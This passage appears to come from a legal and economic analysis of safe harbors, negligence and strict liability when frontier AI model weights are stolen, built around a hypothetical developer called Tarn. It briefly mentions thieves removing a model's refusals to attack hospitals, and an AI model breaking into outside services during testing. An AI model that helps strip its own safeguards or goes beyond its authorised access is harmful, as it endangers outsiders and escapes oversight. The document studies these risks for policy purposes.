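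Ball's objection to liability for misuse is stronger here, because a developer would have to pay for crimes it could not have prevented. A supporter could reply that the bill is limited to catastrophes and that the victims could not have prevented them either. Strict liability also compensates victims only up to what the developer and its insurers can pay. The bill does not require insurance, so a developer with a dangerous model and few assets could leave most of its victims uncompensated.

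### Verification in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, shows how outside verification and liability can be separate questions. Its July 2026 text would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations to assess the largest developers. The bill improves on the state laws in two ways that matter after a theft. It refers to "nonpublic" weights instead of "unreleased" ones, so it clearly covers a model that customers can use but not download. It also treats any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one has been hurt.

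The organizations would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A developer with a favorable assessment might ask a court to defer to that assessment, based on Geistfeld's principle that courts should respect a considered policy choice. But in a negligence case, the court would have to decide a different question, whether the developer took reasonable care.

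Suppose a model brings $10 billion in expected benefits a year and creates $1 billion in expected catastrophic losses, so it easily passes an assessment that compares benefits with risks. Suppose also that the developer omitted a $20 million security measure that would have prevented $50 million of those expected losses. The omission barely affects the assessment, but it was careless under Hand's formula because the measure cost less than the losses it would have prevented. A court could accept the assessment in full and still find that the developer should have bought the measure.

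## Whether safe harbors lead to better security

Supporters of safe harbors expect companies to improve their security to earn legal protection. Governor DeSantis vetoed Florida's bill because he expected companies to do the minimum. Both predictions can be right, because a safe harbor tends to move companies toward the level of care it requires. It gives companies that would have spent less a reason to spend more, and companies that would have spent more a reason to cut back.

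### What a developer would spend

An invented example shows how large these effects could be. A developer spends x million dollars a year protecting its weights. The yearly chance that someone steals them and causes harm is 0.10 × e^(−x/50), and the harm is $5 billion, all to outsiders. The chance is 10% with no spending, 3.7% at $50 million and 1% at $115 million.

The yearly cost to society, in millions of dollars, is the spending plus the expected harm:

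x + 500e^(−x/50)

Spending another $1 million reduces the expected harm by $10e^(−x/50) million. Extra spending is worthwhile until that reduction falls to $1 million, which happens at x = 50 ln 10, or about $115 million. The expected harm is then $50 million and the total cost is about $165 million.

If the developer knows that courts require it to spend $115 million, it will spend that amount and owe nothing after a theft. If it spent less, it would be liable, and its spending plus expected damages would exceed $165 million.

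Suppose a legislature gives complete protection to any developer that spends $50 million. The developer cuts its spending to $50 million and saves $65 million a year. Expected harm rises from $50 million to $184 million, so outsiders bear about $134 million more and recover none of it.

Compliance does much less damage to security if it is only evidence of care. Suppose a developer that spends $x million, where x is at least 50 but less than 115, persuades the court with probability q that it took enough care, and otherwise pays for the harm. Its expected cost in millions of dollars is x + (1 − q) × 500e^(−x/50), which it compares with the $115 million that would remove all risk of liability. If q is below about 0.63, the developer still spends $115 million. Just above that threshold, its spending drops to about $65 million, and once q exceeds about 0.73, it spends only the $50 million that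 the code requires.

In this example, treating compliance as evidence leaves security unchanged unless courts accept the evidence in nearly two-thirds of cases. Hurwitz and Lu's finding that compliance is almost never conclusive is mildly reassuring, but they did not measure how often it persuades a jury. A judge who routinely told jurors to defer to a code could produce nearly the same result as a statutory safe harbor.

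### Developers that cannot pay

Even without a safe harbor, negligence law may not make companies careful enough. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, pointed out that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes and that its victims may never sue. Regulation avoids both problems because it applies before anyone is hurt, but regulators usually know less than a company does about the risks it creates. He concluded that using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone.

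If the developer in the example can pay only $1 billion, it treats a $5 billion loss as a $1 billion loss. It minimizes its costs by spending about $35 million on security and accepting the risk of being sued, which leaves $250 million of expected harm. A binding minimum of $50 million reduces expected harm to $184 million. The same problem arises if the developer can pay in full but victims have only a one-in-five chance of tracing their injuries to the stolen model and suing successfully.

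| Rule | Developer's spending | Expected harm to others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, developer can pay in full | $115 million | $50 million | $165 million |
| Safe harbor at $50 million | $50 million | $184 million | $234 million |
| Compliance persuades the court 60% of the time | $115 million | $50 million | $165 million |
| Compliance persuades the court 70% of the time | $55 million | $167 million | $222 million |
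| Negligence, developer can pay only $1 billion | $35 million | $250 million | $285 million |
| The same developer with a binding minimum of $50 million | $50 million | $184 million | $234 million |

A voluntary safe harbor would also persuade this poorer developer to spend $50 million, because escaping liability is worth the extra $15 million. Even victims would gain slightly as a group, because their expected uncompensated losses would fall from $200 million to $184 million. But a binding minimum that leaves liability in place would reduce those losses to about $147 million.

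With these numbers, a safe harbor at $50 million improves security only at developers that could pay less than about $1.36 billion. A legislature that wants to protect the public therefore has more reason to offer it to small developers than to rich ones. Texas limits its protection from punitive damages to small businesses, but SB 813 and SB 3444 would have offered their broader protection to the largest developers too.

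Regulators often set a low minimum because they expect liability to encourage further care. Shavell's working paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives a numerical example in which the harm a party could cause ranged from $10,000 to $100,000. With regulation alone, the best standard required each party to spend $86.12 on care. When liability also applied, and each party had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued after an accident, the best standard fell to $70 because potential liability led most parties to spend more than that anyway.

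A legislature that turned the $70 standard into a safe harbor would remove the reason for setting it so low. Shavell noted that complying with regulation does not generally make a party immune from liability, and his model supports that rule.

### Uncertainty and hindsight

The best argument for a safe harbor is that courts do not announce in advance what they will require. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that this uncertainty can lead a company to take too much care or too little. It may do more than the law probably requires because greater care improves its chance of avoiding liability altogether, or do less because a careless company may also escape liability.

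The amount of uncertainty determines which effect is stronger. If the developer in the example thinks a court's requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere within $20 million of $115 million, it spends about $131 million. If the range is $50 million on either side, the two effects cancel out and the developer spends $115 million. If the range is $100 million on either side, the developer spends about $104 million.

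These results assume that a careless developer pays for the whole harm. Calfee and Craswell also found that if it pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, uncertainty leads to too little care, never too much. Under that rule, a range of $50 million on either side would reduce the developer's spending from $115 million to about $96 million. The difference could matter after a theft of weights, because the developer may argue that the thief would have succeeded even against reasonable security.

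Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, concluded that a binding minimum helps if uncertainty would otherwise make companies take too little care, but makes matters worse if it would make them take too much. When liability and regulation are both useful, the minimum should normally be lower than the ideal level of care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, completed its argument by adding a mild assumption.

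Kolstad and his co-authors, like Shavell, assumed in their 1987 working paper that a company could meet the minimum and still be negligent. Their case for a low minimum therefore doesn't support a low safe harbor.

Uncertainty can be expensive for a company even when it doesn't change the company's behavior. In the example with a range of $50 million on either side, the developer spends the usual $115 million but also expects to pay $25 million in damages. Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large corporations will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. For society, the $25 million is mostly a transfer, because victims receive it. Society loses the lawyers' fees, any distortion in security spending, and any useful models the developer decides not to build.

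Courts may also set the requirement too high because they know a theft occurred. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those deciding in advance thought the precaution was necessary, but 57% of those who learned a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking it.

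Judges can also show hindsight bias. In a 2001 study, Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found that American magistrate judges who knew how an appeal had ended rated that result as more predictable. The judges were asked to predict a legal outcome, not to decide whether a company had been careful, so the study doesn't show whether the bias affects that kind of decision.

Courts that judged security in hindsight would raise the developer's costs, but only up to a point. If they demanded $150 million of security after every theft, the developer would spend that instead of $115 million. The extra $35 million would prevent only $25 million of expected harm, wasting $10 million. If courts demanded $200 million, the developer would find it cheaper to spend $115 million and pay damages after a theft.

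In this example, hindsight wastes at most about $18 million a year, which happens when courts demand about $165 million of security. The $50 million safe harbor costs society $69 million a year compared with the ideal, so it would do more harm than the hindsight it is meant to correct. A safe harbor would have to require at least $78 million of security to do better than hindsight at its worst.

### What the example leaves out

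The example assumes that the developer loses nothing when its weights are stolen. If the theft also cost the developer $3 billion, it would spend about $90 million on security even with complete protection from lawsuits. The best level of spending would rise to about $139 million, so the developer would still spend too little, but the owner of a valuable model has a reason to protect it even under a safe harbor.

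Another assumption is that every dollar buys useful security. A code requires particular measures, some of which may suit a developer's systems badly. If a safe harbor led a developer to move money from a good defense to a less useful one listed in the code, security could get worse on the same budget. But a code written by experts might show an inexperienced developer how to get more protection for the same money.

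Using a fixed q also simplifies what would happen in a real trial. A court that accepts compliance as evidence would probably be more impressed by $100 million of well-chosen security than by $50 million, which would give the developer a reason to go beyond the code. The sudden fall in spending at q = 0.63 depends partly on the assumption that every developer spending between the two levels has the same chance of persuading the court.

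Finally, the ideal level of care and the chance of harm are both known in the example. A legislature that knew the ideal level was $115 million could make it the safe harbor requirement, and the developer would spend exactly the right amount with no uncertainty. The danger comes from setting the level without that knowledge, especially if companies help choose it.

Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, has studied how people respond to safe harbors in other fields. Her law school's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025) gives her example of lobbyists, who tend to spend exactly $10 on food and drink for an official when the government will not question spending up to that amount. Security codes may similarly encourage companies to do no more than the codes require, even though they could do more.

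Her example from Texas schools is more troubling. In 2004 the state's education agency told school districts that it would not flag their special education policies for an audit if no more than 8.5% of their students received special education. Districts could legally exceed that threshold, but administrators wanted to avoid an audit. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The final share is suspiciously close to the threshold, but the figures alone do not prove that the threshold caused the whole decline.

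Morse (2025) argues in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* that safe harbors can harm people who remain outside them, particularly when intermediaries treat compliance as compulsory. In AI security, an intermediary might be an insurer or a large customer that accepts only developers following the listed code. A developer with a different, stronger security system could then have to rebuild it or lose business, even though the statute made the code optional.

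### Does compliance mean better security?

A safe harbor can improve security only if companies that comply are harder to break into. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) tested the written standards rather than the companies. Six researchers examined three American standards for federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid line by line, assuming that an organization followed each standard literally and did nothing else.

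The researchers read the standards literally and found 148 security concerns. Four outside experts assessed 49 of them, confirmed 36 from their own experience, considered 10 plausible and rejected 3. One concern was that the tax standard required procedures for restoring a system from a backup after an attack but did not require anyone to check whether the attacker had also infected the backup. All four experts had seen auditors use these documents as checklists, so the researchers' literal reading resembles how some audits are done.

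The experts assessed a selection weighted toward the more serious concerns, so their high rate of agreement may not apply to all 148. The study also did not count actual breaches. Two of the experts worked for New York City, whose defenses went beyond the tax standard and dealt with several of the problems. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) later studied how organizations add their own measures to fill gaps in compliance programs. A safe harbor that protected organizations for following the standard alone would give them less reason to keep those measures.

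In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) investigated whether certifiers enforce a standard. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle find, and ordered scans from six commercial services. After each scan they fixed only what the service required, then asked it to scan again.

All six services eventually certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best left 7 of the 29 detectable flaws unfixed. Others approved by the payment card industry's standards council left 15 or 18, and two unapproved services left 20 and 25. The most expensive service, at $2,995 a year, used the same scanning system as one that charged $495. When the researchers scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool, 86% had at least one violation that should have prevented certification.

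The study covered remote scans, not the on-site audits required of the largest merchants, and it did not show that merchants with more violations suffered more thefts. The study is still a warning for any AI safe harbor that relies on private certifiers, because a certifier that finds more problems may lose customers.

On-site audits can fail too. Auditors certified the retailer Target under the payment card standard in September 2013, but Stevens and colleagues note that it suffered a breach that November. Thieves took details of about 40 million cards. Heartland Payment Systems passed an assessment in April 2008 and announced in January 2009 that intruders had stolen data from its network. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies.

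Visa's reaction shows why such cases are hard to interpret. Verizon, which investigates many card thefts, reported in 2015 that none of the companies it had examined after a breach in the previous ten years was fully compliant when the breach happened. This may mean that full compliance works well, or that investigators who already know how thieves entered can nearly always find a requirement the company missed. Verizon also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment.

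More favorable evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies basic controls such as firewalls, software updates and limits on access. The government reports that organizations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Part of the difference may be because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. But the difference is large enough that some benefit is likely, at least against common attacks that exploit out-of-date software or weak passwords.

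Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2018) partly addressed the selection problem by comparing American hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records, including security requirements, with similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but the improvement did not continue in the following year. Matching hospitals on observable characteristics cannot remove every difference between them, but it gives a better comparison than setting certified companies against all others.

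None of these studies can estimate how well a code would protect a frontier developer's weights. There are thousands of merchants and hospitals, and they suffer many attacks, mostly by criminals looking for an easy target. A frontier developer may face a patient group that specifically wants its weights and will keep trying after the first attempt fails. Basic controls are probably still necessary against such a group, but the number of ordinary breaches they prevent is weak evidence of whether they are enough.

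### Does protection change behavior?

Medicine is a closer test of legal protection because several American states have tried to offer doctors a defense for following approved guidelines. In 1992, Maine began an experiment in which doctors in anesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and radiology could enroll and use compliance with a relevant guideline as an affirmative defense. A patient could not use the guideline against an enrolled doctor who had not relied on it.

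The defense seems to have mattered in court only once during the decade. The state's insurance regulator found no measurable effect on malpractice claims, settlement costs or insurance premiums. The experiment covered only about 20 guidelines, and doctors were not randomly assigned to it, so it was an imprecise test. It also could not show how many injuries doctors prevented by following the guidelines more closely. Still, the legal benefit that attracted doctors to the program was small.

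Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims from Oregon to estimate what a safe harbor would have changed. They estimated that it would have changed the legal outcome in about 1% of the claims. In about 5%, the patient might have avoided injury if the clinician had followed the relevant guideline. The larger potential benefit was therefore safer treatment, but it is impossible to tell from old claim files whether those clinicians would have followed the guidelines if they had been offered a safe harbor.

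Later research suggests that doctors do respond to legal standards. Michael Frakes (2013) studied states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national practice. The gap between these states' use of various treatments and the national average shrank by 30% to 50%. Low rates rose and high rates fell toward the average, which is how a safe harbor should work in theory. Frakes found no change in patients' health.

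Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied a rule closer to full immunity. Active-duty members of the American armed forces cannot sue over negligent care at military hospitals, while their family members can. Frakes and Gruber estimated the effect of this difference using hospital closures, which moved patients into civilian care. They found suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

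That result supports immunity in medicine, where doctors may order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, but it is harder to apply to a frontier developer. Hospitals treat enough patients for researchers to notice if less spending leads to worse outcomes, whereas a developer could cut an important security measure and go years without a theft. Doctors also have professional duties toward their patients, while most people a stolen model might injure are strangers to the developer.

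Maine's experience and Frakes's findings suggest that a safe harbor's effect depends on whether people notice it and expect it to matter. A frontier developer has lawyers who would notice, and a single lawsuit might threaten it with billions in damages, so it would probably respond more strongly than Maine's doctors did. That response would not necessarily improve security, because the doctors Frakes studied moved toward the standard from both above and below.

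The state data security laws should eventually provide more direct evidence, but their effects are hard to study. A company that operates nationally cannot rely on Ohio's defense everywhere, so comparing breaches in Ohio with breaches in other states would understate the effect of a nationwide safe harbor. Reported breaches are also an imperfect measure of security, since a company with better monitoring can discover more of them.

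### How quickly a standard ages

A safe harbor set at the right level will become too weak if attackers improve and the standard stays the same. In the invented example, suppose better hacking tools double the chance of harm at every level of spending. The best level of spending would rise from $115 million to $150 million. If the safe harbor stayed at $115 million, a developer that spent only that much would leave $100 million of expected harm, twice as much as before. Under the $50 million safe harbor, the expected harm would rise from $184 million to $368 million, and the developer would have no reason to respond except to protect its own interests.

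The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Before April, no model had compromised even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

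Standards can also require measures that experts no longer recommend. The tax standard that Stevens and colleagues examined required users to change their passwords regularly, which can encourage them to write the new ones down near their computers. The researchers concluded that an organization might have made a better decision without the rule. A safe harbor based on such a standard would reward a company for keeping a harmful practice.

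Updating a standard requires someone to report its flaws and someone with authority to correct them. The same researchers found no clearly defined process for reporting problems in the standards they studied, although their work led to one change in the payment card standard. A frontier security code would need a confidential way for developers to report successful attacks, because publishing the details too soon could help other thieves.

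Frequent revisions to a framework make it harder for companies to stay within a safe harbor. Ohio gives them a year to adopt a new version, which is reasonable for a business with old equipment and a small security staff. But a known weakness in a frontier developer's security could become easy to exploit within that year. A shorter period would keep the safe harbor's requirements closer to current threats but give the developer less time to plan and test its changes.

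A legislature could instead define the required security by the attackers it must stop, as the EU Code of Practice does, so that the requirement rises as attackers' tools improve. But a developer couldn't know whether it qualified until someone judged whether its defenses were good enough, which would remove much of the certainty a safe harbor is meant to provide. A fixed list of measures could preserve more certainty if protection for each one expired after a few months unless experts renewed it, and if urgent warnings took effect sooner.

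## A worked case: duty, breach and causation after one theft

Suppose a company called Tarn develops a frontier model and sells access to it online. Tarn has signed the EU Code of Practice. Its Security Goal covers criminal groups and insiders, it has implemented every measure in Appendix 4, and an outside firm that reviewed its security in February found no serious problems. In April, a criminal group uses a previously unknown software flaw to take over a machine that Tarn trusts to decrypt the weights and copy them.

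The group removes the model's refusals and in August uses it to attack hospitals in the United States and Germany. Patient monitors fail, and thirty patients suffer injuries before staff notice. The attack also spreads to a warehouse, where it shuts off the refrigeration and spoils $2 million of medicines, and to an online shop, which closes for six days and loses $3 million in sales. Nobody can find the thieves, so the victims sue Tarn. They argue that Tarn should have required two employees to approve any copying of the weights, a measure that Appendix 4 does not list.

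Tarn's compliance is good evidence that it took reasonable care. But the case also depends on three questions that compliance doesn't settle: whether Tarn owed these people a duty, whether the law compensates their losses, and whether the missing measure would have stopped the thieves.

### Does Tarn owe strangers a duty?

Tarn will first argue that it had no duty to protect people it had never dealt with from a criminal it did not control. If the court agrees, Tarn wins no matter how poor its security was.

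Under section 7 of the third Restatement, someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. Whitfield Law's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* quotes an exception that lets a court deny or limit this duty in a whole class of cases for reasons of principle or policy. Under section 37, someone whose conduct did not create the risk owes no duty unless a special rule imposes one. The dispute is therefore about whether Tarn created a risk or merely failed to stop a criminal. Stapleton (2009) points out that the Restatement never defines "creating a risk".

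The victims can point to section 19, under which conduct may be careless because it foreseeably permits someone else's misconduct. They can also say that if Tarn had not built the model, there would have been nothing to steal. But Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) argue in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* that these sections describe what the Restatement's drafters wanted rather than what courts do. Courts have dismissed claims against a manufacturer after terrorists made its fertilizer into a bomb, and against gun manufacturers over shootings by criminals.

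The manufacturers in those cases had sold their products, whereas Tarn still controlled its weights when the thieves took them. A comparison less favorable to the victims is the owner who leaves the keys in a car, which a thief steals and crashes into someone. According to Goldberg and Zipursky, about twice as many states bar the injured person's claim against the owner as typically allow it. Many other states allow it only if the owner ignored an obvious, heightened risk of theft.

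The closest precedent favors the victims. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to a company in Florida, and an employee, Robert Stevens, inhaled it and died. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax came from one of their laboratories and that poor security had let someone take it. She said that samples had been missing from the government's laboratory as early as 1992. According to the Eleventh Circuit, the government replied that it had no duty to protect a stranger and could not control an unidentified criminal.

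In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court rejected that defense. It held that the laboratories owed the public a duty to guard against theft, whether or not samples had gone missing before. The laboratories had chosen to work with an exceptionally dangerous substance, and members of the public could do little to protect themselves once it was loose. The court regarded careless storage as part of working with the substance, so it rejected the claim that the laboratories had merely failed to act.

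Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, relies on *Stevens* in discussing a case much like Tarn's, in which an insider steals a badly protected model and uses it to kill many people. He concludes that negligence law applies but American product liability law does not, because the developer never sold or distributed the model. He accepts that courts sometimes make exceptions for criminal misuse, but in his reading they often decline to when someone steals a dangerous thing from the defendant and the resulting harm is severe and highly foreseeable.

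Tarn could argue that its model is nothing like anthrax, since customers routinely use it to write code and answer questions. That argument is weaker if the model can also find unknown flaws in hospital software, an ability that Tarn's report to the AI Office under the Code would describe. An American court would probably find that Tarn owed the patients a duty, but none has yet decided a case about stolen weights.

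English law starts closer to Tarn's position. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), Lord Goff said that people generally have no duty to prevent others from deliberately causing harm. One of his exceptions covers someone who carelessly creates a source of danger that a third party may foreseeably "spark off". The patients would have to show that the weights fall within this exception.

### Which losses count?

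The general duty of care protects people's bodies and property, as Lawfare notes, and is much more limited for other kinds of harm. The injured patients therefore have the strongest claims. The warehouse can claim for its spoiled medicines, which are property, and usually for the profit it would have made on them.

The online shop's claim would probably fail before a court examined Tarn's security. Nothing the shop owned was damaged, so its $3 million loss is purely economic, and Ramakrishnan writes that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid such loss only in narrow circumstances. One reason is that these losses spread without obvious limit. If the shop could recover, its suppliers could claim for lost orders, and the suppliers' employees for lost overtime. The shop might argue that the attackers damaged its property by erasing its files, but American courts disagree about whether data counts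 as property.

Ramakrishnan would extend the duty to some economic losses, for example if a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer. His proposal covers released models that misbehave on their own, so it would not clearly help a shop attacked by thieves. In Germany, section 823(1) would also exclude the shop's loss, but a French court could award compensation for it.

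### Does the thief's crime break the chain?

Tarn next argues that the thieves, not Tarn, caused the injuries. They broke in, removed the safeguards, chose the hospitals and launched the attack, all deliberately and months after Tarn's alleged mistake. Courts once gave this argument great weight because they looked for the last wrongdoer before the injury. The Illinois Supreme Court still used similar reasoning in 2004, when it rejected a public nuisance claim against gun manufacturers partly because crimes came between the sales and the shootings.

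The victims answer that theft is the risk security is supposed to prevent. If a crime could always break the chain of causation, a company with a duty to guard against theft would never be liable for failing to do so. According to Open Casebook, the second Restatement already provided that a crime does not cut off liability if it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence, or if the conduct was negligent because that crime was likely.

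Section 34 of the third Restatement limits liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this with a defective car that stalls on a railroad track. If a train driver has time to stop but hits the car out of malice, the carmaker is not liable for the death of the person in the car, and it would not be liable if a sinkhole had swallowed the car either. Both events are too strange to be among the risks that made the defect dangerous. On this approach, someone else's crime relieves the defendant of liability only when it is that unexpected.

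Tarn would probably lose this argument, because an attack on a hospital is an unsurprising use of a stolen model that is good at hacking. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) describes a similar rule that a lower court applied in a case about an injured rescuer, under which even an intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if both the crime and the type of harm were foreseeable. Tarn would have a stronger argument if the thieves had hit a cyclist while driving away with the weights, because developers don't secure models to prevent traffic accidents.

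Steenson (2023) explains that the third Restatement moves foreseeability from duty to breach. In states that follow it, a jury would usually decide how foreseeable the theft and the attack were, so Tarn would find it harder to have the case dismissed early.

Even if Tarn loses, the thieves' share of the blame may reduce what it pays. Suppose a jury finds the thieves 75% responsible and Tarn 25%, and a patient's damages are $1 million. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient would collect $250,000 from Tarn and, in practice, nothing from the thieves. Other states would make Tarn pay the full million, particularly because its fault lay in failing to guard against this crime. Where Tarn owes only its own share, its compliance could persuade jurors to make that share smaller.

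### Would two approvals have stopped the thieves?

The patients must also prove that the precaution Tarn omitted would have prevented their injuries. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts like this one would succeed against Tarn's existing security, and 35 would succeed if two employees had to approve any copying. The approval rule would have stopped 25 of the 60 successful thefts, or about 42%. The thieves would therefore probably have succeeded anyway, so the claim fails.

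If the measure would have reduced the successes from 60 to 25, it would have stopped 35, or about 58%, and the patients could pass the test. In general, the absence of a measure is more likely than not to have caused the thieves' success only if the measure would have cut their chance of success by more than half.

A precaution can fail this test even if Tarn was clearly careless to omit it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that such a group attacks Tarn, and that a successful theft would cause $4 billion of harm. Cutting the chance of success from 60% to 35% would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year. If the measure costs $30 million a year, Tarn should have adopted it under Hand's formula, but it would have prevented only 42% of the thefts that succeed without it. If a developer knew courts would apply the test this strictly, liability would give it no reason to buy any measure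 that prevents fewer than half of such thefts.

The patients' case is also harder because the thieves might have attacked the hospitals with a free model if they had not stolen Tarn's. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they needed the stolen one. Even if requiring two approvals would have stopped 58% of the thefts, the chance that it would have prevented the injuries is 80% of 58%, or about 46%. Jurors rarely multiply probabilities like this, and may just find that each step was more likely than not. But a careful defense lawyer would point out that the steps must all be true together.

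No one will know these percentages exactly, and evidence about the theft can change them. If Tarn's records show that the thieves controlled only one employee's account, a second approval would very likely have stopped them, but it would have been useless if they also controlled the approval system. The root cause analysis that Tarn must send to the AI Office could therefore be some of the most important evidence in a civil case, if the victims can obtain it.

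American courts sometimes relax the proof of causation they require. According to a comment to section 28 of the third Restatement, quoted by Ramakrishnan, many courts are lenient about causation when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear and the claimant has gathered what evidence is reasonably available. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), where he thought that if conduct was careless because it increased the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a court could find that the carelessness caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back to look for a sailor who had been missing for more than five hours. The sailor might well have drowned anyway, but the court ordered full damages.

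Compliance therefore affects causation indirectly. Tarn had a clean review and all the listed measures in place, which makes it less clear that Tarn was careless and gives a judge less reason to relax the rules for the patients. A developer with obviously poor security could lose even with the same 42%.

*Stevens* shows that establishing a duty may not be enough for a plaintiff to win. The Florida court left causation for trial, and the government argued in its *Defendant United States' Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Subject-Matter Jurisdiction* (2011), among other things, that its conduct had not in fact caused the death. The government settled with the family later that year for $2.5 million.

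German judges normally have to be convinced that the carelessness caused the injury, so a 58% probability would not be enough. French courts can award part of the damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. If the measure would have had a 42% chance of stopping the thieves, a patient with losses of €1 million might recover about €420,000. Many American states allow similar awards in medical cases but seldom in others.

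### Strict liability

If Tarn were strictly liable, its compliance with the Code would be no defense. The patients would still have to connect the stolen model to their injuries. But they would not have to show that two approvals would have stopped the thieves, so the 42% figure would no longer be an obstacle.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that courts should treat advanced AI like blasting or nuclear waste, because some risk remains however careful a company is. He wrote after an OpenAI model broke into several outside services during testing. He also argues that strict liability would spare judges and juries from deciphering the latest research to decide what reasonable care requires. He admits that the doctrine has traditionally covered activities that threaten physical harm. It would therefore fit the patients' claims much better than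 the shop's.

Courts have disagreed about whether companies that store explosives are strictly liable for harm after a theft. In *Yukon Equipment*, the Alaska Supreme Court held a company strictly liable after thieves blew up its storage site, even though the site apparently complied with federal rules on location. Thieves had broken into the company's storage at least six times before, so the court did not think the crime extraordinary enough to excuse the company. But the Washington Court of Appeals (1984) refused to apply strict liability when explosives, apparently stolen from a quarry or its storage site, went off in a university dormitory about 300 miles away, because it did not consider this the kind of harm that makes storing explosives abnormally dangerous. New Mexico's jury instruction, *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, covers the use of explosives but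 leaves their storage to negligence or nuisance law.

Tarn's case looks more like the one in Washington, because the injuries happened months after the theft and far from Tarn's buildings. The patients could answer that theft is the only danger in storing weights, whereas explosives are dangerous to store mainly because they may explode on site.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would make AI developers pay for all the harm their models cause while much of the benefit goes to others, so they might withhold useful abilities. This objection is less persuasive after a theft, because a developer can offer a useful model and still store its weights securely. His more relevant point is that an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous under the third Restatement, and more companies are developing powerful models every year. Without a new statute, most American courts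 would probably judge Tarn under negligence law.

### Three changes to the facts

In the original case, Tarn did everything the Code listed. Suppose instead that one of the listed measures, the alerts for copying weights to unknown devices, had stopped working in March and nobody had repaired it. In a second variant, the alerts worked, but the thief was a foreign intelligence service, which Tarn's Security Goal did not cover. In a third, the thieves were criminals again, but Tarn's own testers had copied the weights from the same machine in January and recommended the two-approval rule, and management had done nothing.

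The table gives the likely results for the patients' claims and for Tarn's position before the AI Office. "Settled" means an existing rule gives the answer once the facts are known, and "inference" means no court or regulator has decided the point. The last column shows the likely results if a legislature had extended Ohio's defense to stolen weights and added the Code to its list of frameworks.

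| Facts | AI Office | German court, section 823(1) | American court, compliance as evidence | Ohio-style defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every listed measure in place | No presumption of conformity (settled); probably no infringement (inference) | Claim probably fails on care or causation (inference) | Compliance does not bar the claim (settled); Tarn probably wins (inference) | A conforming program defeats the claim (settled); Tarn's probably conforms (inference) |
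| Copying alerts had lapsed | Departing from the Code is not itself an infringement (settled); Tarn's security probably inadequate (inference) | Judge may infer that the lapse caused the theft; Tarn probably loses (inference) | Lapse is evidence of carelessness, not negligence per se (settled); result depends on causation (inference) | Tarn must have complied with its own program (settled); defense in doubt (inference) |
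| Foreign intelligence service | Result depends on whether Tarn should have expected this attacker (inference) | Claim probably fails (inference) | Patients must still identify a reasonable precaution (settled); claim probably fails (inference) | Defense probably succeeds (inference) |
| Testers' warning ignored | Adherence is not conclusive (settled); infringement likely and a fine possible (inference) | Tarn probably careless; causation uncertain (inference) | Jury may find Tarn careless despite its compliance (settled); Tarn probably loses (inference) | No separate exception for ignored warnings (settled); defense may survive (inference) |

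The lapse in the alerts may not be enough for an American patient to win against Tarn, although it looks decisive. Suppose the thieves had a 90% chance of success with the alerts off and 60% with them on. Working alerts would then have stopped 30 of every 90 successful thefts, or only a third. If Tarn had also required two approvals, the chance would have fallen to 35%, so the two measures together would have stopped 55 of the 90, or 61%. To rely on that figure, the patients would have to persuade the jury that Tarn was careless both in letting the alerts lapse and in not requiring two approvals, and Tarn's compliance is still some evidence that it was not careless about the approvals.

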